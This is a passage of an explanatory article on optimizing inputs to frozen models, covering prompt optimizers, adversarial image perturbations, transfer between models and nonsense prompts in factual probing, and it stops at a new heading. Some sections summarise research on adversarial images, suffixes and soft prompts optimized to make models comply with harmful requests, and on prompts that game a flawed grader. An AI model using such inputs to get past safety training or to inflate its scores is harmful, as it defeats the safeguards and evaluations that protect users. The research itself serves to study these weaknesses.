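# Optimizing the inputs of a frozen model: general improvements or exploits of one model

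## What it means to optimize the input of a frozen model

Input optimization means searching for inputs that get better results from a trained AI model without changing the model itself. The input may be a written instruction, a string of odd characters added after a question, or a picture with slightly altered pixels. For language models, the practice is called automatic prompt optimization, and *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts its many methods into a five-part framework. These searches often find inputs that raise the model's score, but it is harder to tell why the score rose. The winning input may be a better instruction that would help any competent model, or it may suit only the model used in the search. It may also raise the score without improving the work being scored.

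### Prompts, tokens, weights and gradients

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the sequence so far, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. A frozen model's weights do not change while somebody looks for better inputs.

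The prompt is the text given to the model. *PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024) builds it from a particular case, such as one question, and an instruction that stays the same across cases, such as "Write a brief answer for the following question". Most optimizers change only the constant part. Below, x stands for the case and p for the instruction and any worked examples included with it.

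For every number that enters a calculation, a gradient gives the rate at which the result would rise or fall if that number changed a little. Training uses the gradient for the weights and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces error. We can also compute the gradient for the input, then adjust the input while the weights stay fixed. This is straightforward for an image, because a pixel can become slightly brighter. Text is made of discrete tokens, so the gradient only suggests which swaps to try. A soft prompt avoids this difficulty by giving the model a set of adjustable vectors in place of words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat soft prompts as a separate branch of the field in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*. Those vectors are defined in the internal coordinates of one model and can't simply be pasted into another, so the question of transfer mostly concerns text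 and images.

### Why people leave the weights alone

People often optimize a model's input because they can't change its weights. Companies sell their strongest models as services that take in text and return text, and *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from that situation. Some users can't further train even a model with public weights, because of engineering or regulatory constraints. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) optimizes prompts for correcting learners' grammar with these users in mind.

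Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran 141 prompt optimizations on eight models for about $800, including evaluations. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared their prompt optimizer with reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights by trial and reward. The prompt optimizer outperformed reinforcement learning by 6% on average across six tasks and used up to 35 times fewer rollouts (complete attempts at a task). The comparison covered only one reinforcement-learning method and one 8-billion-parameter model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites other studies in which the ranking depends on the task.

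Attack researchers optimize inputs for a different reason. An attacker can usually control only the input to a deployed model, so researchers hoping to find weaknesses before attackers do also search over inputs. The technique works for harmless targets as well. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a single suffix, meant to be added to many different prompts, that makes a model answer in German. On the small model Gemma-2-2B, it worked for 90% of the 20 prompts used in the search and 73% of 30 new ones. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, it worked for one prompt in twenty.

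### The objective

Write f(x; θ, p) for the output of a model with weights θ when it receives the case x and the prompt p. Lesort and colleagues use this notation and look for the p with the smallest total error. The same problem in terms of a score is to choose the p that maximizes

S(p) = (1/n) · Σᵢ s( f(xᵢ; θ, p), yᵢ )

The sum runs over n examples. The scorer s grades each output using yᵢ, the information needed for grading, which is usually the right answer. A scorer may be an answer key, a program that runs the output, or another model that judges it. Optimizers use quite different procedures to pursue nearly the same goal, as *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) points out. Researchers usually choose p on one set of examples and report its score on another, because the best score among many candidates is usually partly due to chance. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization*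 (2026) states this practice formally.

The weights θ stay fixed, but the objective depends on them, so the best p for one θ may not be the best for another. This objective causes two difficulties that recur throughout the subject. It does not reward a prompt for working on other models, and it rewards quality only to the extent that s captures it.

### Three families of optimizer

Some optimizers, such as *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), search over tokens. It places a row of blank tokens after the sentence to be classified. For one position at a time, it multiplies the gradient there with the vector of every vocabulary entry to estimate, with little compute, how much each swap would help. It then runs the model on the most promising swaps, keeps the one that gives the right labels the highest probability, and repeats. For judging whether a film review is positive, the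 search found "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". People cannot read this nonsense prompt as an instruction, yet with it the model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of unseen reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand.

Other optimizers search over readable instructions and need no gradient. A language model proposes a new wording, the frozen model runs with it on some examples, the scorer grades the results, and the language model revises the better wordings further. In GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), the proposing model also receives a record of the attempts and written feedback on them. GEPA keeps a pool of candidates that each do best on some example, so that the search does not get stuck refining a single candidate. In one case, it expanded a one-line prompt asking for a follow-up search query into a page of advice on finding what the first search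 had missed.

A third approach trains a second model to write the frozen model's input, changing only the second model's weights. Kong and colleagues train a rewriter that produces a new instruction. The frozen model answers with that instruction, and the resulting score is the reward used to update the rewriter. In *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026), the writer sees ten graded attempts by the frozen model and produces one prompt for the whole task, whereas Asawa and colleagues' advisor writes new advice for every case.

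Which of these methods a person can use depends on their access to the model. Gradient methods need the model's internals, while black-box search works on both open and closed models, as Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* notes. Anyone who wants to use gradients against a closed model has to run the search on an open one and hope the result also works on the closed one.

### Quality and reach

The question of quality is whether an optimized prompt that scores higher also produces better work. Wahi separates J, the average of the reward that people intend, from Ĵ, the average of the proxy that the optimizer maximizes. The S(p) above is a Ĵ. When it rises, J may rise, stay the same or fall. J stayed the same in a production system that Wahi describes, where a new prompt imitated vocabulary that the judging model scores highly but found defects no more precisely than before.

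Another question, that of reach, is whether the effect holds on other models. Lesort and colleagues raise it when they ask whether optimized prompts are generic or model specific. The two questions are independent, so there are four possible combinations, and an invented example of each makes them easier to distinguish.

A railway company uses a model to answer travellers' questions, and the search adds the line "On public holidays the Sunday timetable applies" to the model's input. The model then gives fewer wrong answers, and so would nearly any other model, because the line supplies a fact that no model could have worked out from the question. This is a general improvement, meaning that real quality rises on the source model, where the search took place, and on models outside the search.

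Suppose a cook converts recipes from cups to grams with a model that tends to drop the last ingredient of a long list. A prompt search finds the instruction "Count the ingredients before you start and again when you finish," which improves the conversions. The same instruction doesn't help another model that never dropped ingredients, and it adds unnecessary counts to the recipe. This is target-specific fit. The improvement is real, and it serves the purpose of the search if the cook plans to keep using the first model.

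A shop grades its replies to complaints with a program that looks for the phrase "your problem is solved". The search finds a string of nonsense syllables that makes one model end every reply with that phrase, whatever else the reply says. This prompt is an exploit, meaning that it gets the score through a weakness and without the quality that the score stands for. Its reach is narrow because the syllables don't have this effect on other models.

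A teacher uses a second model to grade summaries of set books, and this grader gives higher marks to long and confident text. The prompt search finds the instruction "Write at length and never express doubt." Any model can follow it and get higher marks without writing more accurate summaries. This exploit works across models because the weakness is in the grader, which they all share.

Trying the prompts on a fresh model separates the railway's line and the teacher's instruction, which carry over, from the cook's line and the shop's syllables, which don't. This test directly measures whether a prompt works on other models, but it gives only indirect evidence of whether the prompt makes the answers better. Telling the railway's line from the teacher's instruction takes a check that played no part in the search, such as a person comparing the answers with the timetable or a quiz on the set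 book. Reading the prompt does not help much either, since the teacher's instruction is readable and the nonsense prompt of Shin and colleagues raised accuracy against an answer key.

The distinction affects how much one can conclude from transfer. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) makes the common argument that if the optimizer had merely memorized the quirks of its target, its prompts "would not survive being moved". Its prompts from three other vision-language models scored 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points higher, averaged over eight benchmarks, than a prompt that a rival optimizer had produced on the recipient itself. This is good evidence of reach. It is also evidence of quality, but only because the scores measured accuracy against known answers. If the teacher's grader had assigned the scores, the same result would fit an exploit equally well.

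### Native gain, transferred gain and the transfer matrix

Let S(M, p) be the average score of model M with prompt p on examples that the search never used. Let p₀ be the baseline prompt and pᴬ the prompt that an optimizer found on model A. Then

native gain of A = S(A, pᴬ) − S(A, p₀)

transferred gain from A to B = S(B, pᴬ) − S(B, p₀)

In the second formula, A is the source model and B is the recipient model, which took no part in the search. The formula subtracts B's own baseline because, if B is the stronger model, it will outscore A with almost any prompt, and comparing the two models' scores would count B's greater ability as an effect of the prompt.

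A transfer matrix is a table of these gains, with source models along one axis and recipient models along the other. Here is an invented example for three models, in percentage points.

| Source model | Recipient: Ash | Recipient: Birch | Recipient: Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | +9 | +6 | +5 |
| Birch | −1 | +12 | 0 |
| Cedar | +2 | −4 | +7 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the native gains, meaning each prompt's gain on its own model, which are 9, 12 and 7 points. Ash's prompt also transfers to the other models, adding 6 points on Birch and 5 on Cedar. Birch's prompt has the largest native gain but doesn't help the other models, since Ash loses a point and Cedar doesn't change. Cedar's prompt helps Ash a little and lowers Birch's score by 4 points. Transfer between two models can depend on the direction, as Ash's prompt helps Birch but Birch's prompt slightly hurts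 Ash. The six cells off the diagonal average about +1.3, but they range from -4 to +6.

Each column shows which prompts suit a user of that model. For Birch, its own prompt works best, Ash's is acceptable and Cedar's should be avoided. But the table doesn't show whether the 9, 6 and 5 points in the top row come from better answers or from one trick that exploits the scorer in all three cases. Layouts also vary, so it helps to check whether the source models are in the rows or the columns. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) puts them in the columns.

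Real matrices are less tidy, as in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tests eleven models from four families on deciding whether one statement follows from another. Off the diagonal, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average, and here too the result depended on direction. With 400 test items, a single cell could easily be off by a couple of points through chance, so the average is more reliable than the result for any one pair.

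Karpo and Chernodub tested four models on grammar correction, each with its own optimized prompt and with those of the other three. Their measure penalizes needless corrections more than missed ones. Each model did best with its own prompt, beating the baseline by 1.5 to 3.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's prompt also raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 3 points, while Gemini's prompt lowered the score of the small open model Qwen3-8B from 50.7 to 23.6. Karpo and Chernodub computed these scores on the same sentences they had used to select the prompts, which favors each model's own prompt. Qwen3-8B also received fifteen sentences at a time with Gemini's prompt but five at a time in its baseline run, so the prompt's wording may not explain the whole drop.

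## Image perturbations that fool several classifiers

Before prompt optimization became common, researchers debated what optimized images exploit. An image classifier gives a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "plane". An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier choose a wrong label. The debate peaked in 2019 and was over whether these perturbations exploit "bugs" or "features". A bug is a fault of one classifier, so a perturbation that relies on it should work only there. A feature is a pattern that helps predict labels, so a perturbation that manipulates it should also fool other classifiers trained on similar images.

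### How to compute a perturbation

The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Take a frozen classifier f, a picture x of a dog and a target label t, say "plane". The loss L(f, x, t) is a number that falls as f gives "plane" a higher probability. PGD computes the gradient of this loss for every pixel and changes the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the total change now exceeds a limit ε, PGD moves the picture back to the nearest one within the limit. Then it repeats:

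xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · ∇ₓ L(f, xₖ, t) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back within the limit. The limit may apply to each pixel separately, commonly at 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. It may instead apply to the overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An attacker who does not care which wrong label the classifier gives can drop the target and raise the loss on the correct label.

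A perturbation transfers if the perturbed image also fools a recipient classifier, meaning one that the perturbation was not optimized against. For a targeted attack, the strict count includes only cases where the recipient also assigns the target label, such as "plane". It is not obvious why perturbations transfer at all, since the two classifiers have different weights and may have different architectures (arrangements of layers).

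### Training a classifier on wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an explanation. They define a feature as any function g that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose there are two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

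E[ y · g(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it remains useful when an adversary picks the worst permitted perturbation δ for each picture:

E[ min over δ of y · g(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but a tiny change to the picture can reverse what it predicts. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns to rely on a faint texture as readily as on ears or a tail if both predict the label equally well.

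Nobody can list the features of a large network and check them one by one, so Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea indirectly:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. Pick a new label for each training picture, and use PGD to perturb the picture until the classifier gives it that label.
3. Store the perturbed picture under the new label. To a person, the collection now looks mislabelled, with dogs filed under "cat" and so on.
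4. Train a new classifier from scratch on this collection.
5. Test the new classifier on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

When the new labels were chosen at random, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original collection. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new one would have learned nothing useful and been right about 10% of the time.

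The random version has a possible flaw. A perturbation toward "cat" might also make the picture look very slightly more like a cat in the ordinary sense, and the new classifier could learn from that. Gabriel Goh investigated this leakage in an invited comment for the online journal Distill. According to the overview by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Goh found that the leakage contributed a little.

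A second version of the experiment controls for leakage by basing the new label on the old one, so that every dog gets the same wrong label, every cat gets another, and so on for all ten classes. A classifier that relied on the visible content of these pictures would learn the wrong classes and do worse than chance on the ordinary test. The new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy, and Goh found no evidence that leakage affected this version. On a set of larger photographs in nine classes, the random and consistent versions gave 87.9% and 64.4% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

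Ilyas and colleagues also counted how often the classifier from the second version gave the shifted label, the one that the visible content would have taught it. It did so for 16.2% of test pictures, far less often than it gave the correct label. They then repeated the procedure with perturbations from a robust classifier, which had been trained on perturbed pictures to resist them. The result reversed, with 5.8% correct labels and 65.5% shifted ones. A robust classifier makes little use of brittle patterns, so perturbing pictures against it does not add such patterns, and the visible object is the main thing left to learn from.

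The experiment also suggests why perturbations transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures made with one network, a ResNet-50. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled normally trained classifiers of each architecture. The perturbations more often fooled classifiers whose architectures scored higher on the ordinary test after training on the relabelled pictures.

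They infer that the brittle patterns come from the data. Classifiers trained on similar photographs learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one classifier also reverses it for the others. The trend covers only five architectures, and one that resembles the ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for that reason alone. The retraining result is stronger evidence because it shows directly that the perturbations contain something that predicts the labels of untouched photographs.

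### Perturbations that fit only one classifier

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, another of the Distill comments, repeated the retraining experiment successfully and then built perturbations for which it fails. Nakkiran's starting point was that PGD may pick up real patterns without needing them. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so a gradient that points toward "plane" will tend to make the dog picture bluer. To get rid of such patterns, Nakkiran trained ten more classifiers, identical in design to the source classifier f but with different random starting weights, and searched for the picture with the lowest value of

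L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes f toward the wrong label t, and the second keeps the ten other classifiers, f₁ to f₁₀, predicting the correct label y. A perturbation that works by manipulating a widely shared pattern would also mislead those ten, so the search avoids it. Nakkiran then tested the resulting images on a newly trained classifier not used in the search.

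| Limit on the change | Search | Success on the source | Success on a new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Each pixel | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Overall size | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Overall size | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The two searches are almost equally successful on the source classifier, but their results differ on a new classifier and in retraining. Nakkiran's classifiers retrained on ordinary PGD perturbations with consistently shifted labels got 23.7% of ordinary test pictures right when the perturbations had a per-pixel limit and 33.2% when they had an overall limit. Those retrained on the non-transferring perturbations got 2.5% and 2.8% right. They gave the shifted label to more than 70% of the pictures, which means they had learned from the visible objects rather than the perturbations.

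Nakkiran also showed that a classifier can be fragile even when the data contains no brittle pattern. In an artificial task, the pictures are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the training labels are wrong. A simple rule that checks whether the picture is dark or light withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. A network trained on 10,000 such pictures until it had memorized nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The same network had still been robust after one pass through the training data, so the fragility came from memorizing the errors.

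In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had meant to claim only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, and that fixing the bugs in classifiers will therefore not remove the problem. They also took Nakkiran's counterexample as support for their account of transfer, because its perturbations do not transfer and a new classifier cannot learn anything from them. When the team added these perturbations to the plot of the five architectures, the new point fell on the trend line.

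I think a fair reader has to grant both sides most of what they wanted.

 

Bugs and features both exist, but it remained unclear how common each is. Nakkiran's answer was that it depends on how one searches. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They attacked a classifier with PGD, trained four more copies of it from different random starting weights, and measured how far each successful perturbation moved the copies' average output. They compared this with the typical distance between the outputs for ordinary pictures of the two classes. With a limit of 3/255 per pixel, 39.6% of the successful perturbations moved the copies' average output by less than a tenth of that distance, which makes them close to pure bugs. With a limit of 8/255, only 0.2% did. Bugs evidently need smaller changes, and when the limit allows larger ones,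 PGD mostly manipulates patterns that the copies share.

This measure treats an effect on the copies as the sign of a feature, so it can't by itself prove that transfer and features are linked. Crawford and colleagues therefore tested the link in other ways. Retraining on consistently relabelled pictures gave 33.4% accuracy with ordinary perturbations and 7.8% with Nakkiran's non-transferring kind. After small random crops, flips, rotations and color changes, ordinary perturbations still produced the target label 95.1% of the time, whereas 85.7% of the pictures with non-transferring perturbations went back to their correct label. They add that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

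### Raw inputs and internal representations

Vision-language models take in both pictures and text. Two research teams reported in 2024 that pictures optimized to make one such model comply with harmful requests did not work on others, even though perturbed pictures transfer between classifiers and adversarial text transfers between chat models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trace the difference to where the perturbation enters the model. A network converts its input into a series of internal representations, which are long lists of numbers passed from layer to layer. An attack in data space changes the raw input, such as the pixels, while an attack in representation space changes these internal numbers.

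The mathematical argument uses two networks that represent the input differently but always give the same output. The first computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) represents the input as H numbers and w holds the final weights. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the final weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and its inverse cancel, so the outputs are identical for every input, and any change to the pixels changes both outputs by the same amount.

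Adding a perturbation δ to the representation instead changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation, the strongest attack on the first network is equally likely to move the second network's output in the intended direction or the opposite one. On average, the size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first. For H = 4,096, a typical width for language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is about 1.2%.

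Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, varying only the random seed. They then took 20 pictures of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make the classifiers assign all of them to a chosen wrong class, optimizing on one, three, five or seven classifiers at once. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the remaining classifiers as on those used for optimization, or slightly less well. Perturbations of the internal layers also worked on the classifiers used for optimization but mostly failed on the others. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the representations have not yet diverged much there. Optimizing on more classifiers did not noticeably improve transfer.

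With language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are adjustable vectors that take the place of words. They optimized 80 vectors on one model to make it answer harmful requests, then gave them to other models with the same vector length. Across eight models and five repetitions, the vectors almost never worked on any model except the one they were optimized on. Soft prompts did transfer consistently among 13 closely related models, which the researchers made by further training a single Llama model with 3 billion parameters and saving it at intervals. The related models' representations of the same text pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means identical directions), while the similarity between independently developed models was below 0.05.

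This comparison supports the account's claim about alignment, that a perturbation transfers if the two models respond to it in the same way. The distinction between raw inputs and internal states is less firm. An image is literally raw input to a vision-language model, yet the image attacks failed to transfer. Gupta and colleagues answer that text is the real data for such a model, and that an image acts more like a perturbation of its internal state, because a separately trained component converts the image into vectors for the language model. They did obtain transfer by optimizing those vectors directly against the language model, which fits this reading. Text attacks also transferred unevenly. A single adversarial suffix optimized on two vision-language models could succeed anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time on the 14 others.

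Nakkiran's perturbations are another reason not to assume that changes made in data space will transfer, because they change raw pixels and still almost never do. The mathematical argument concerns two networks that compute exactly the same function, so any pixel change affects both in the same way. Separately trained classifiers agree on most ordinary photographs but not on every possible image, and Nakkiran searches for images on which they disagree.

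### What the classifiers share

How two classifiers were trained, as well as the data, can affect what they have in common. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared ordinary classifiers with robust ones on 2,000 photographs, averaging over 32 pairs of source and recipient for each combination. Robust recipients were harder to fool than ordinary ones when the perturbations came from ordinary classifiers, with 48.1% accuracy compared with 32.9%. They were easier to fool when the perturbations came from other robust classifiers, with 13.2% accuracy compared with 26.6% for ordinary recipients.

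A tester who had tried only ordinary sources would have concluded that the robust classifiers were fairly safe. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) warns that for programs that detect faked images, too, a low transfer rate may only mean that the source and the recipient are a poor match. In that study, transfer depended on whether the detectors shared an underlying network or earlier training, and the relative importance of these factors varied with the type of attack.

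Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many of the shared patterns are small parts of things people recognize, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They trained a classifier on randomly relabelled pictures, so that it should have learned only brittle features, and tested it on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust ones. It scored between 21% and 24% on most of these test sets, about twice the 10% expected from guessing. With consistently shifted labels, which control for leakage, the scores were only 11% to 14%, so the overlap between brittle and robust features is real but may be modest.

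Adding the pattern to a photograph of a dog does not produce a picture of a cat, even if the pattern comes from a real cat and several classifiers may label the result "cat". In the example of the teacher's grader, an exploit worked across models because one flawed scorer graded them all. Here, each classifier makes the error itself because it learned the same brittle pattern from similar photographs. Testing on more classifiers trained on those photographs would probably produce more agreement on the wrong label.

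The pattern still helps to predict the right label on unaltered photographs. It stops being a reliable sign of a cat once someone can search for it directly and add it to a picture of anything else.

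## Nonsense prompts that retrieve facts

Language models also respond to inputs that make no sense to a person. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers studied such inputs mostly through tests of factual recall. LAMA, a benchmark from 2019, removes a word from a statement of fact, as in "Dante was born in ___", and measures how often a model's most probable word is correct. It covers 41 relations, such as place of birth, religion and manufacturer, with up to 1,000 facts for each. A model may give a wrong answer because it hasn't learned the fact, or only because the sentence is a poor prompt for it, so researchers began to search for better prompts.

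### AutoPrompt, 2020

Shin and colleagues ran AutoPrompt, their gradient search, on BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks. For the fact that Jens Evensen is a citizen of Norway, BERT receives his name, five placeholder tokens and a blank for the country. The search looks for five tokens that work for every person. Each step uses the gradient on a batch of training facts to pick candidate tokens, then tests them on a fresh batch to choose which to keep, because a token may suit one batch by luck.

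For citizenship, the search found the prompt "m³ badminton pieces internationally representing". With it, BERT named the right country about 46% of the time, while the hand-written template "[person] is [country] citizen" never produced the right country. One reason is that a nationality fits the template more naturally than a country. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) reports that, for Evensen, BERT answered "Danish" with the template and "Norway" with the nonsense prompt.

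Across all 41 relations, AutoPrompt scored 43.3%, compared with 31.1% for hand-written prompts and 34.1% for prompts that an earlier team had mined from Wikipedia or paraphrased. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than people had estimated.

### Recalling and guessing

That conclusion assumes that the prompts only help BERT recall what it already knows. The search used up to 1,000 training facts per relation. None of them appeared in the test, and Shin and colleagues barred the search from using proper nouns or known answers as prompt tokens. But the training facts still show which answers are common. For the relation "position held", the search produced the prompt "explorers voting municipal → consecrated". Zhong and colleagues found that, with this prompt, BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test.

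Zhong and colleagues checked how much a prompt can learn from the training facts by optimizing prompts for a BERT with random weights, which stores no facts. AutoPrompt got no answers right with this model, but it got some right when only the word vectors were random. They then divided the test into easy and hard facts, counting a fact as easy if a simple word-counting classifier or a partly or wholly randomized BERT could predict it after training on the same examples.

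| Prompts | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |

Most of AutoPrompt's gain is on facts that a model could have guessed. The gain is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge, although BERT may know some of these facts rather than guess them.

Readable prompts can benefit from guessing too. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that "x was born in y" scored 40.3% on where people *worked*, while "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%. On a test they built in which every answer to a relation is equally common, the accuracy of hand-written prompts fell from 30.4% to 16.5%, because the model kept giving the answers that are common in LAMA. A search that maximizes the LAMA score will favor prompts that match LAMA's answer distribution, whether or not they express the relation. *Give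 Me the Facts!*, a 2023 survey of the field, still treated the source of the gains as unclear and listed both overfitting to the answers and closer resemblance to the training text as possible causes.

### Soft prompts and their nearest words

Zhong and colleagues also dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of real tokens. Their method, OptiPrompt, produces a soft prompt made of vectors, each with 768 adjustable numbers for BERT-base. They measured its accuracy at 48.6%, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt. On the hard facts, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 33.0%, so the improvement was not confined to facts that are easy to guess.

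An obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the result can be almost any text. They chose a text in advance, wrote c for its word vectors, and searched for the soft prompt p with the lowest value of

ℓ(p) + γ · dist(p, c)

The first term is the error on the task, and the second is the squared distance from the chosen text, multiplied by a small weight γ of 0.01. They tried 62 irrelevant texts on five classification tasks with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. On average, accuracy was within about 2% of an unrestricted soft prompt's, and the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by about 94%. One soft prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, though its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts.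 Another rated film reviews, and its nearest words were a line of computer code. Soft prompts kept close to a correct description of the task did no better than those kept close to irrelevant text.

Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons. First, each word is the nearest word to infinitely many vectors in the region around it. Second, the network's many layers can turn a small movement within that region into a large change in behavior. The researchers warn that a supplier could hide harmful behavior in a soft prompt whose nearest words look harmless.

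Soft prompts are tied to one model's internal coordinates, and they can't be copied at all to a model with vectors of a different length. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a workaround that trains a separate projector to convert one model's vectors into another's. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, tried copying soft prompts directly between seven models with vectors of the same length. Accuracy was below 5% for every pair except those that matched a model with its distilled version, a smaller model trained to imitate it. Those pairs scored between 11.9% and 41.0%, probably because the smaller model had started from the larger one's word vectors. Converting BERT-base's soft prompts to their nearest words cut accuracy on BERT-base itself from 48.3%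 to 1.2%.

Soft prompts do sometimes transfer between related models. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), soft prompts trained on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B worked unchanged on its successor Qwen3.5-9B in some domains. They beat written descriptions of the same prompts on 18 of 20 datasets.

### RLPrompt, 2022

Other models can at least take real tokens as input. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to write prompts token by token, using a frozen model's performance as the reward. To discourage prompts that make one label very probable for every input, they added a large bonus for each correct classification. With 16 training examples per class and five-token prompts, RoBERTa-large averaged 75.8% on seven datasets, compared with 68.6% for hand-written prompts and 56.7% for AutoPrompt.

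The prompts were mostly gibberish. One that helped GPT-2 change the sentiment of restaurant reviews was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When Deng and colleagues restricted the search to fluent text, a combined score for content, style and fluency dropped from 61.4 to about 47. Yet one of their hand-written instructions scored 62.3, so good readable prompts existed and the restricted search missed them.

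They then moved two-token prompts for judging film reviews between seven models. Each row below is a model that used the prompts, and each column is the model on which the team found them. The scores are percentages of correct judgments, averaged over five runs. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Model tested | From RoBERTa distil | From RoBERTa base | From RoBERTa large | From GPT-2 distil | From GPT-2 small | From GPT-2 medium | From GPT-2 large |
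|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa distil | 78.5 | 71.3 | 76.8 | 73.1 | 79.3 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| RoBERTa base | 79.5 | 88.2 | 84.6 | 77.5 | 80.9 | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| RoBERTa large | 77.2 | 89.9 | 90.7 | 82.5 | 86.7 | 90.5 | 87.8 |
| GPT-2 distil | 65.5 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 65.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 59.3 | 75.4 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 61.4 | 83.2 | 80.9 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 82.1 | 82.5 |
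| GPT-2 large | 59.8 | 87.8 | 78.8 | 75.4 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 88.1 |

The models averaged 82.9% with their own prompts and 76.4% with prompts from other models. On RoBERTa-large, four of the six prompts from other models beat the hand-written prompt's 82.8%. Prompts could even transfer between model families with little loss, as RoBERTa-large scored 90.5% with GPT-2 medium's prompts.

Deng and colleagues concluded that prompts transfer well from smaller to larger models and badly in the other direction. RoBERTa-base's prompts scored slightly higher on RoBERTa-large than on RoBERTa-base, whereas RoBERTa-large's prompts fell from 90.7% to 76.8% on the distilled version. But the distilled version reaches only 78.5% with its own prompts, so most of that drop occurs because it is a weaker model. Relative to what the receiving model scores with its own prompts, moving prompts to a larger model in the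 same family lowers the score by 6.8 points on average, and moving them to a smaller one lowers it by 4.6. By that measure, the results give no reason to prefer moving prompts to larger models.

Some of the prompts may work on other models because they contain ordinary cues. For reviews, the search often chose words such as "Absolutely", "downright" and "Really", and the models had to fill the blank after them with "great" or "terrible". Such words come before strong opinions in the training text of any English model. Deng and colleagues found that "Absolutely" alone gave 91.7% accuracy on RoBERTa-large and 87.8% on GPT-2 large. The prompt "imentariesariesaryary", which reached 80% on RoBERTa-large for sorting news, is harder to explain.

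### Fifteen models, 2023

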